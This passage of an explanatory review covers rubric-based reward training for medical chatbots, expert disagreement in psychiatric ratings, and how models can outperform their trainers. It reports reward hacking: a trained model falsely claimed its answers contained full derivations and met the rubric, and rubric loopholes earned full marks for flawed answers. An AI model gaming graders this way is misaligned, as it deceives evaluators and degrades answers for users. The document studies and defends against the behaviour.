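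A model can also learn to win credit from the judge by claiming that its answer is good. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, fine-tuned a model on answers written to satisfy science rubrics, then trained it further with the rubric as its reward. One answer that was supposed to derive a formula instead stated that it contained the full derivation and met the rubric, and it received full marks. A keyword search found such claims in 75% of the model's answers. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for these claims, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. They also had judges quote the text supporting each verdict and checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. How the model is prepared before rubric training matters too, because a model prepared by a different method hardly ever made such claims.

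### Good verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues' most troubling result came from the medical run with the strong judge. They had the three panel models compare pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from its base model. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld.

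Rating without the rubric on a seven-point scale, the panel scored the trained model about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness, one lower for relevance and almost one lower for factual correctness. The rubrics help to explain this pattern, because in a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. A physician who can list what a good reply should mention still cannot list every way a reply could mislead.

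Even in HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians, criteria about what an answer contains carry 76% of the weight. Adding a criterion against rambling may not help, because judge models may fail to apply it. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that one judge model identified only 14% of the overlong replies in a set of 100 invented chatbot conversations.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the way the points add up. Both explanations are probably right, since regrouping the same criteria recovered part of the loss but left most of it.

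In both studies, judge models rather than clinicians scored the trained models' answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge's agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on complex responses it fell to 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician. The judge panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study agreed with human graders about as well as such graders usually agree with one another. These checks suggest that the effect is probably real, but its size is less certain, particularly because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once.

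### Who should write the criteria

Experts' rubrics are expensive. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for an AI tool that turns recorded consultations into medical notes. An accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes and cost about $29.50, while OpenAI's o3 wrote one for about two cents.

Two rubrics from clinicians and one from o3 were then used to rank ten notes for each of 823 cases. For early versions of the tool, the clinicians' rankings agreed with each other better than with o3's. The median correlation was between 0.47 and 0.57 for two clinicians and between 0.34 and 0.44 for a clinician and o3, on a scale from −1 to 1. For later versions, o3's rankings agreed with a clinician's as well as a second clinician's did, or slightly better, but most of those notes scored near the maximum, which made them hard to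 rank. Canvas Medical, which makes the tool, paid for the study and used the rubrics to evaluate the tool, not to train a model.

Machine-written rubrics do much worse on cases chosen to be difficult. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them with a worse answer that was longer, tidier or more confident. Seven judge models picked the better answer 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with rubrics written by people. Generating more rubrics or refining them made little difference. Choosing difficult pairs makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary answers, but training pushes a model towards answers that score well without being good.

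One prompt asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked for the rate. Model-written rubrics with 13 to 15 criteria covered only 40% to 54% of what the human rubric writers considered essential.

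*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with tasks that demanded a conclusion the supplied evidence could not support. In one, the evidence included no trials of whether the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the question demanded a probability. A generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. An answer written to exploit this scored 100, and an honest answer scored 36. Across 150 tasks, such attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time, while rubrics that followed a checked record of what an honest answer could claim never failed. The exact rates are uncertain, because using a different model to check for dishonesty more than doubled one of them.

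Generated rubrics have nevertheless worked well in training when the model that wrote them was given a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Models trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, those trained with rubrics generated from a reference answer scored 35.9%, and those trained with rubrics generated without one scored 32.0%. A physician may therefore be able to make much of the same contribution by writing one good answer and having a model draft the criteria from it. But all these scores measure rubric coverage, which rose in the other study while appropriateness fell.

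Physicians can also correct rubrics that a model has drafted. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. One physician revised each draft, a second checked the revision, and they repeated this until they agreed. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. The project took 632 hours, or about five and a half minutes per rubric, including the time three physicians spent choosing between two answers to each question. This pace raises doubts about how closely they read. Even so, training on the result raised a small model's score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 5.2% to 22.9%.

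Lyu and colleagues then worked with physicians to condense the rubrics into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions. *APTER* (2026) supports reusing experts' work in this way. Training with criteria from a shared framework defined by experts gave a HealthBench score of 50.5, compared with 47.3 when a model invented the criteria separately for each question. Showing a model examples of human rubrics for similar questions seems to help less. In *RubricRAG* (2026), this made the model's rubrics closer to the human ones in wording but not in meaning.

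It is sensible to have a model draft the routine criteria and ask the expert for the ones it tends to miss. *AdaRubric* (2026) found that experts rated generated rubrics for software agents only slightly below expert-designed ones, with the main gap in unusual cases. For the man with the tight chest, the physician's time is best spent identifying what would make a fluent answer dangerous and which questions the model should not answer as asked.

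### Finding the loopholes first

A developer can look for loopholes in a rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote an answer that earned full marks but contained a serious fault. If a second model confirmed the fault, a third revised the rubric. The system checked that the bad answer now lost points and that the revision had kept the sound criteria, then repeated the process. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

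Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77% of the time, compared with 74% for the best competing method. Models trained with them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. AI models did every step, including deciding what counted as a serious fault. A physician could usefully make that decision instead.

Automatic revision can introduce new loopholes into a rubric. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a language model revised a rubric until the rubric scored experts' scientific writing above a model's. It did so by the fourth revision, including on papers that the model had not used to revise it. But some of the new criteria gave each section credit for restating material from the whole paper, which favoured fluent imitations over the writing of experts who had deliberately left things out.

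Another remedy changes the rubric during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step and scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look "well-organized", then earns reward only some of the time. The method can also drop nearly identical criteria as a group. If three such criteria were instead removed separately, each with a 50% chance, all three would disappear only one time in eight, so the trick would usually still earn reward.

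To measure the effect, the researchers had a stronger judge, about 20 times as expensive, score the model every 20 steps. The score of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. With dropout, average scores late in training were up to 7 points higher in science and 3 in medicine, but peak scores were about the same. Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. It also would not put answer A ahead in the earlier example, because randomly removing criteria reduces both answers' totals in proportion, so B still scores higher on average.

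Stopping training in time may matter as much. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had peaked, so it didn't show when to stop. They found a signal that does, without needing a panel. The model answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises while the model is learning what the rubric asks for, and in all four runs it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

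### A procedure for writing and testing a rubric

The physician can do most of the following without knowing how GRPO works, and the developer can do the rest.

1. Write two answers before any criteria, one that you would send to the patient and one that sounds good but would put him at risk. The criteria have to tell them apart.
2. Make each criterion a single yes-or-no question about the answer, and include any fact needed to decide it. "Gives appropriate advice" leaves the judge to supply the medicine. "Tells him to call an ambulance now" does not.
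3. Mark the conditions that no amount of other good advice can make up for. The developer turns them into groups or vetoes and shows you how your two answers score.
4. For each group, write down what would spoil it, such as a referral that appears only after several paragraphs about antacids. Include invented facts and unnecessary tests.
5. Have the model produce several answers, and pick the best and the worst before looking at any scores. The developer runs the judge three times on each. The best answer's lowest score should beat the worst answer's highest. Shah and colleagues used this test, and only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics their clinicians created passed it.
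6. Mark a sample of answers yourself, criterion by criterion, and compare your verdicts with the judge's. An average can hide one criterion that the judge always gets wrong. The judge should consider each criterion separately, quote its evidence and be able to reply that it cannot tell. Showing it a few marked examples may help a little. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on students' answers to college chemistry exam questions, five examples raised agreement with human graders from 78.0% to 80.7%.
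7. Ask the developer to edit a good answer and watch the score. Rewording it should change almost nothing. Deleting the referral should cost a lot. Adding a list of loosely related conditions, or a sentence claiming that the answer is complete, should earn nothing.
8. Check which criteria produce the differences in score. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, found that spelling and tone, two of 16 criteria, accounted for 45% of the AI models' lead over Korean students. Cut the weight of anything this easy.
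9. Try to cheat. Ask a colleague and a language model for answers that would get full marks and that you would never send. Repair the rubric, rerun the earlier tests and try again until new attacks stop working.
10. Before training starts, set aside some questions and a separate set of criteria about the main decision, and choose a second judge from another company. The developer scores the model on these at regular intervals, and you read some of the answers without the rubric. If the training reward rises while these scores fall, stop and go back to the last version that was still improving.

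## What to do when experts disagree

A rubric that satisfies one physician may not satisfy a colleague. One might send a patient with a tight chest straight to hospital, while another would first ask how long it has felt that way. If both provide training data, the developer has to combine their judgments into one reward, usually by taking the average or the majority. This works well when experts share a standard and sometimes make mistakes in applying it. When their standards differ, the average may reflect a standard that none of them holds.

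### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two experts give the same verdict. This can mislead, because some verdicts match by luck. If two physicians each approve 80% of answers at random, they will agree on 68% of all answers on average (0.8² + 0.2²).

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

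$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the disagreement that would result from assigning all the ratings to the answers at random. For numerical scores, both can be averages of squared differences. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no better than chance. A common rule is not to rely on data with an alpha below 0.67.

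The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{other}}}$$

The $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ term measures how much stricter some raters are than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{other}}$ covers everything else, including slips. By a widely used guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

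Suppose one expert scores five answers 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and a stricter expert scores them 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Both rank the answers in the same order, yet the variance is 0.5 between answers and 2 between raters, so the ICC is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. The two ratings of each answer differ by 2, so $D_o$ is 4. Two ratings drawn at random from the ten have an average squared difference of 3.11, so alpha is 1 − 4/3.11, or −0.29.

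A negative alpha therefore means that ratings of the same answer are further apart than ratings picked at random. Careless guessing would give an alpha near zero, so an alpha clearly below zero means that the experts differ systematically. They don't necessarily rank the answers in opposite orders.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, tested whether psychiatrists agree about how a chatbot should respond to people with mental health problems. The researchers wrote messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying the severity of the symptoms and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 replies.

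Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rubric, rating practice replies and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean, expert A | Mean, expert B | Mean, expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
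| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

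Every ICC is in the poor range. The negative alpha for boundaries comes largely from a steady gap between experts' scores, like the one in the five-answer example. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that expert A scored 4.

Averaging the three experts' ratings raises the ICC for boundaries only to 0.223. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, reaching 0.75 would take about 32 such psychiatrists. Their average would be stable, but it could still be a compromise between incompatible standards.

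Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Ratings differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations as about those on suicide, but seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

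A typical rating was only about half a point from the average, so the poor coefficients are less worrying than they seem. Most replies scored fairly well on most factors, so there was probably little real variation for the ICC to detect.

### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A put safety first and began by asking "could this hurt someone?" Expert A generally passed replies that did no harm, even if they offered little help.

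Expert B wanted replies that would lead people to seek help. A safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again.

Expert C emphasised culture and the user's stage of development. Expert C gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot knows so little about the user. Expert A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to provide therapy.

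Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are differences of principle that better calibration could not remove. The interviews support this, but the rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. To score 4 for boundaries, a reply needed both a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. Expert C seems to have read the first requirement literally, while expert A accepted a referral as enough. If the rubric had scored the two requirements separately, the experts could probably have agreed on what every reply contained. They would still have disagreed about whether the disclaimer was necessary, but the developer could have answered that one question before anyone rated 360 replies.

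Expert C gave high scores on the two harm factors. In the rubric, a 5 means no harm, so expert C saw the least harm of the three. The researchers took these scores to mean that expert C saw more harm, which is partly why they also describe this expert as consistently strict.

The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and each outlook came from just one of them, so we can't tell how common any outlook is. The messages were invented, and the psychiatrists judged single replies without the patient history or follow-up questions they would have in a clinic. Expert B pointed out that raters had to imagine the person receiving the reply and might each imagine someone different. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement could come from experts being inconsistent in their own ratings.

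### Agreement in other projects

Other clinicians have agreed much more closely on a similar subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, and their alpha was 0.77.

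The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. The most serious fault in each aspect determined its rating. The clinicians trained together beforehand, and the researchers checked their agreement after every 30 conversations.

Even so, the six clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time. In the most common disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". All six worked for Spring Health, the company developing the test, so they may share habits that clinicians elsewhere don't have.

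*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI reported that the clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations in 2025 agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

Agreement in ordinary RLHF varies too. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's early preference data. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2023 study of chatbot comparisons in which human evaluators agreed more than 80% of the time.

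| Who judged | What they judged | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raters for Anthropic's early data, cited by Wang and colleagues | Which of two answers was better | About 63% |
| Evaluators in the 2023 study, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas | Which of two answers was better | Over 80% |
| OpenAI's clinicians | Whether a reply was desirable | 71–77% |
| HealthBench physicians | Whether an answer met a criterion | 77.5% of cases unanimous |
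| Bentley and colleagues' clinicians | Safety, in four categories | Alpha 0.77 |
| Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists | Eight factors, each from 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.147, ICC 0.269 (pooled) |

It would be a mistake to rank these projects by their numbers. An agreement of 77% and an alpha of 0.77 are very different results. The HealthBench physicians judged that answers met the criterion 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. The share of the remaining distance to full agreement that they covered was

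$$\frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

OpenAI did not report how often its clinicians judged replies desirable or undesirable. By the same calculation, 74% agreement would become 0.48 if they judged half the replies desirable, but only 0.19 if they judged 80% desirable.

Agreement also depends on the outputs being compared, because nearly identical ones are hard to choose between. This may have happened with the pages that Apple's designers ranked. These figures therefore cannot show whether experts are more or less consistent than ordinary raters. Testing that would require both groups to judge the same outputs on the same scale.

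### What averaging does to a disagreement

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that she can't see the point of going on. A directive reply tells her to call a crisis line now and gives the number. An exploratory reply asks what has happened and whether she is thinking about suicide. A compromise gives the number and then asks one question.

| Reply | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
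| Directive | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Exploratory | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A model trained on the averages learns to write the compromise, though neither expert ranks it first. This may be a good outcome if both experts would be content to send it. But the outcome depends more on how the scores average than on anyone's clinical decision. If both experts had given the compromise a 3, it would have had the lowest average, even though it would be the only reply that neither expert scored 2 or lower.

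Comparisons give a different result. The experts split one to one on each of the three pairs, so a reward model trained on their choices would score all three replies equally. If the developer adds a third expert who thinks like expert 1, the directive reply wins both its comparisons two to one. The model's approach to a suicidal user would depend on which experts the developer happened to recruit.

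Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons in effect uses a Borda count. This voting rule ranks options by how often they beat the others, regardless of how strongly anyone prefers them. Averaging cancels out experts' independent mistakes, but here neither expert has made a mistake.

### Telling an error from a difference of principle

Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to error, ambiguity, the identity of the annotator, impossible tasks and subjectivity. All five can look the same in the data.

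The most direct test for error is to show experts some cases again without telling them. If a psychiatrist scores the same reply 4 one week and 2 the next, the difference cannot come from a fixed principle. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at the same breast biopsies. When their first diagnosis was atypia, a borderline category, they repeated it only 53% of the time.

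A consistent difference between experts, in contrast, suggests that they are using different standards or reading the scale differently. In HealthBench, differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Yes-or-no criteria may leave less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for boundaries.

Experts may also disagree because they have to guess about the patient. In a subset of HealthBench, physicians had separately marked which conversations lacked context or were ambiguous. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Adding the missing details should therefore remove some disagreement, although these categories explained only about 3% of it.

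For the disagreements that remain, the developer can ask each expert for a reason. "I missed the dose" points to an error, while "I saw that, but I don't think it matters" points to a difference in standards. People can also invent a principle afterwards to justify a slip, so the developer should check whether the stated reason predicts the expert's verdicts on new cases. For example, the developer could test Expert C's rule about disclaimers by adding a disclaimer to some replies and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

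### Resolving the disagreement or keeping it

When experts disagree because they read a criterion differently or lacked information, the easiest remedy is clearer instructions. Bentley and colleagues' form shows how specific the items can be. The form may not be the reason their clinicians agreed, though, because the clinicians, the conversations and the scale also differed from those in the psychiatrists' study.

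Discussion helps when one expert has noticed something the other missed. The experts should rate separately first, and the developer should keep those ratings so that a later consensus does not hide their initial disagreement. If they still disagree, a majority or a senior colleague can decide. Bentley and colleagues used the majority rating for 113 of their 450 judgements and the psychologist's rating for the one three-way split. Jafari and colleagues object that long discussion may produce conformity, and that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists.

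There is still a strong case for consensus. A chatbot can send the woman only one reply at a time, and the standard of care she gets shouldn't depend on chance. A developer also can't test whether a model is safe without deciding what counts as a failure.

The argument for preserving disagreement is that a single label hides which cases experts dispute, and mistakes in those cases may do the most harm. Patients and crisis-line volunteers might also reject a standard that all the psychiatrists consulted accept.

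A developer can combine the two aims. Experts could agree on a minimum, such as never describing a method of suicide and always telling someone in immediate danger how to get help. Above that minimum, the developer could keep the experts' different judgements.

One way to preserve experts' different outlooks is to train a separate reward model for each. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a related method for judging sequences of actions. It uses a single reward model, in which specialised parts can learn different criteria and another part sets how much each contributes. Separate models leave less data for each outlook, and someone still has to choose which one to use. For a crisis line, the developer could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits it. But with a general chatbot, Jafari and colleagues point out, there is no way to know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

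Another option is a reward model that predicts the spread of judgements. Wang and colleagues' model generates many possible scores for an answer, so its scores for the directive reply could cluster around 2 and 5 rather than at 3.5. In tests against repeated human ratings, its predictions split into more clusters as people disagreed more. A cautious developer could subtract the standard deviation from the average, which would give the directive reply 2 and leave the compromise at 4. Although the spread shows that the experts disagree, subtracting it favours the compromise even more than plain averaging does.

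The developer can also avoid training on disputed answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) presents a method for two judge models that could be adapted for experts. When the two judges' scores for an answer differ by more than a set share of the scale, the method replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. The training algorithm then neither encourages nor discourages the disputed answer. In the crisis example, only the compromise would be undisputed, so all three replies would get a reward of 4 and the model would learn nothing from them. With a larger group, it would learn from the replies the experts agreed about. Jafari and colleagues suggest that, once the model is in use, cases similar to those that caused strong disagreement should go to a person or get a more cautious response.

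None of these methods can settle whether a chatbot should remind people in distress that it is an AI. That is a policy decision, and someone at the developer should be accountable for it. OpenAI took this responsibility when it set its own standard for sensitive conversations. Whoever decides should hear from clinicians with different outlooks and from people who have used such services, then publish the rule, the reasons for it and the main objections. The psychiatrists can then judge whether a reply follows the rule, even if some of them would have chosen a different one.

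## How a system comes to exceed the people who train it

A model that learns from three psychiatrists may eventually write better replies than any of them. A model crosses the production threshold when its work is better than its trainers' own, and a separate judgement threshold when its trainers can no longer tell its good work from its bad work.

Ordinary feedback still works between the two thresholds. A physician with ten minutes might write a sound but hurried reply to the man with the tight chest. A model past the production threshold would write a clearer one, and the physician could still see that it was better and reject a version that didn't mention the ambulance. A weak model can also cross the judgement threshold first, if its mistakes look convincing enough. Both thresholds depend on the task, so a model may write better discharge letters than its trainers and still be much worse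 at difficult diagnoses.

### Judging is often easier than producing

Preference comparisons and rubrics only require the expert to recognise good work. Suppose one in ten of a model's replies is as good as the physician's own on her best day. If the model writes 16 replies to a prompt, the chance that at least one is that good is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

If a subject expert can pick out an unusually good reply from the system, training can make such replies typical. She can also reward a reply that is better than anything she would have written herself.

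Judging work can take much less time than doing it. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, the tasks take an expert seven hours on average, while graders took a little over an hour to compare finished versions. The difference is sometimes smaller. For example, to notice that a long contract lacks a clause, a lawyer may first have to work out everything the contract should contain, which is a large part of drafting it.

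### Independent errors cancel

Suppose three trainers answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and the developer trains on the majority answer. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever all three or exactly two of them are right:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

A model that learned these majority answers perfectly would be right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of its trainers. With five such trainers, the figure would rise to 83.7%.

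If the three trainers always make the same mistakes, the majority makes them too and stays at 70%. Hiring more people with the same blind spot, such as physicians who learned the same outdated guideline or who consult the same chatbot, does not help. Voting can also reduce accuracy. On questions that each trainer gets right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent trainers is right 35.2% of the time.

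A language model can produce something like a majority vote without anyone counting votes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave that name to cases where a model outperforms every expert whose data it learned from:

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that if every expert is equally likely to have answered each question, a model that simply reproduces the experts' mix of answers cannot outperform the best expert, because its average reward is the average of the experts' rewards.

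The model has to favour the most common answers. A developer can make it do so by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model produces less likely outputs. If 70% of physicians' replies to a message recommend urgent care, a model that has learned this mix recommends it about 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost every time at a temperature near zero.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

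Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained small models to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without giving them the rules or showing them the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three difficulty levels.

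The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player often plays reasonable moves until one serious blunder. Because different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position is often sound.

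The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. These players' moves varied less, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure this, so there were probably fewer individual errors to cancel out. A rating of 1500 is well within the amateur range. Zhang and colleagues stressed that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

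### One model combines many specialists

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the chess work to knowledge that different people hold. They invented facts about fictional people and places that no model could have learned in pretraining. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs about these facts written by simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs.

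With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers differed, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. The result was much worse in the yes-or-no example because everyone who is wrong there gives the same wrong answer.

Real people often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know well. A model can still outperform them all if each person mostly writes about what they know. For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that this requires

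$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\right] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ answers question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a training answer to $x$ came from $a$. The experts who answer a question must therefore tend to be the ones who are better at it.

Suppose a cardiologist is right about 90% of heart questions and 50% of skin questions, and a dermatologist is the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If the developer assigns questions at random, a model that reproduces their mix of answers is also right 70% of the time. If the developer instead sends 80% of the questions in each field to the specialist in that field, the model is right 82% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), more often than either doctor.

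A model can also combine facts when no single expert knew all of them. A cardiologist might write that a certain condition calls for a certain drug, and a pharmacist might write that this drug is dangerous with a common antifungal. A model that learned both facts could warn a patient who takes the antifungal, although neither expert wrote that warning. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required one fact from each of two simulated experts. Their experiments support all three routes, but only for looking up and combining facts, which is a small part of a physician's judgement.

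### Optimisation searches beyond the demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can take a model further from its trainers' examples, because it rewards answers that the model finds for itself. In RLHF, the model that best balances reward against the penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives one outstanding reply 1% of the time, and this reply earns 5 points more than each of the others. With $\beta = 1$, its weight becomes 0.01 × e⁵, or 1.48, against 0.99 for all the other replies together, so the trained model would give it 60% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, that falls to 11%.

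No trainer needs to have written such a reply, but the reward model has to score it correctly. If the reward model overrated a rare bad reply, the formula would boost that reply just as much. This is how the rubric-trained medical models came to write long answers in which the referral was hard to find.

### Weak labels can draw out knowledge from pretraining

A model is pretrained on far more medical text than any physician has read, but its answers may not make good use of it. A trainer's labels may teach the model which parts of what it has already learned are relevant, even if some of the labels are wrong.

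In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea by using a small model in place of a human trainer. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger pretrained model on those imperfect labels. The strong model consistently did better than its teacher, which the researchers called weak-to-strong generalisation. To measure it, they also trained the strong model on correct labels and calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

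$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

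On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the loss function to favour confident predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This is a reason for caution about expert training, because that task is the closest to learning from a physician's marks.

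He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, asked whether a weak teacher should attempt hard problems badly or easy ones well. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on solutions to either hard mathematics problems or easier parts of the same problems. The model sometimes learned more from the hard problems, even when 90% of their solutions ended in a wrong answer and the solutions to the easier parts were all correct.

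The number of wrong steps in the reasoning mattered more than the number of wrong final answers. Two teacher models each got about 90% of final answers wrong, but the student of the one with more faulty steps scored 12 percentage points lower on a standard mathematics test. Training on hard problems together with their easier parts usually worked better than training on hard problems alone. In the main comparison, however, the wrong solutions to hard problems came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the student. They probably contained a lot of good reasoning that a truly weak teacher could not have supplied.

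By 2026, researchers were trying to explain when and why weak-to-strong generalisation occurs. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses it mathematically as a way of eliciting latent knowledge, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) focuses on what pretraining contributes. Other researchers have extended the idea to image models and multi-step reasoning, or asked whether it still occurs when the data contain misleading correlations.

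Physicians' mistakes may be harder to overcome than those of a small model. A small model's errors can look like noise to a stronger model, which then has little to learn from them. But a language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may easily predict a common medical misconception and repeat it. Burns and colleagues raised this concern, but their experiments could not settle it.

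### Tasks that a program can check

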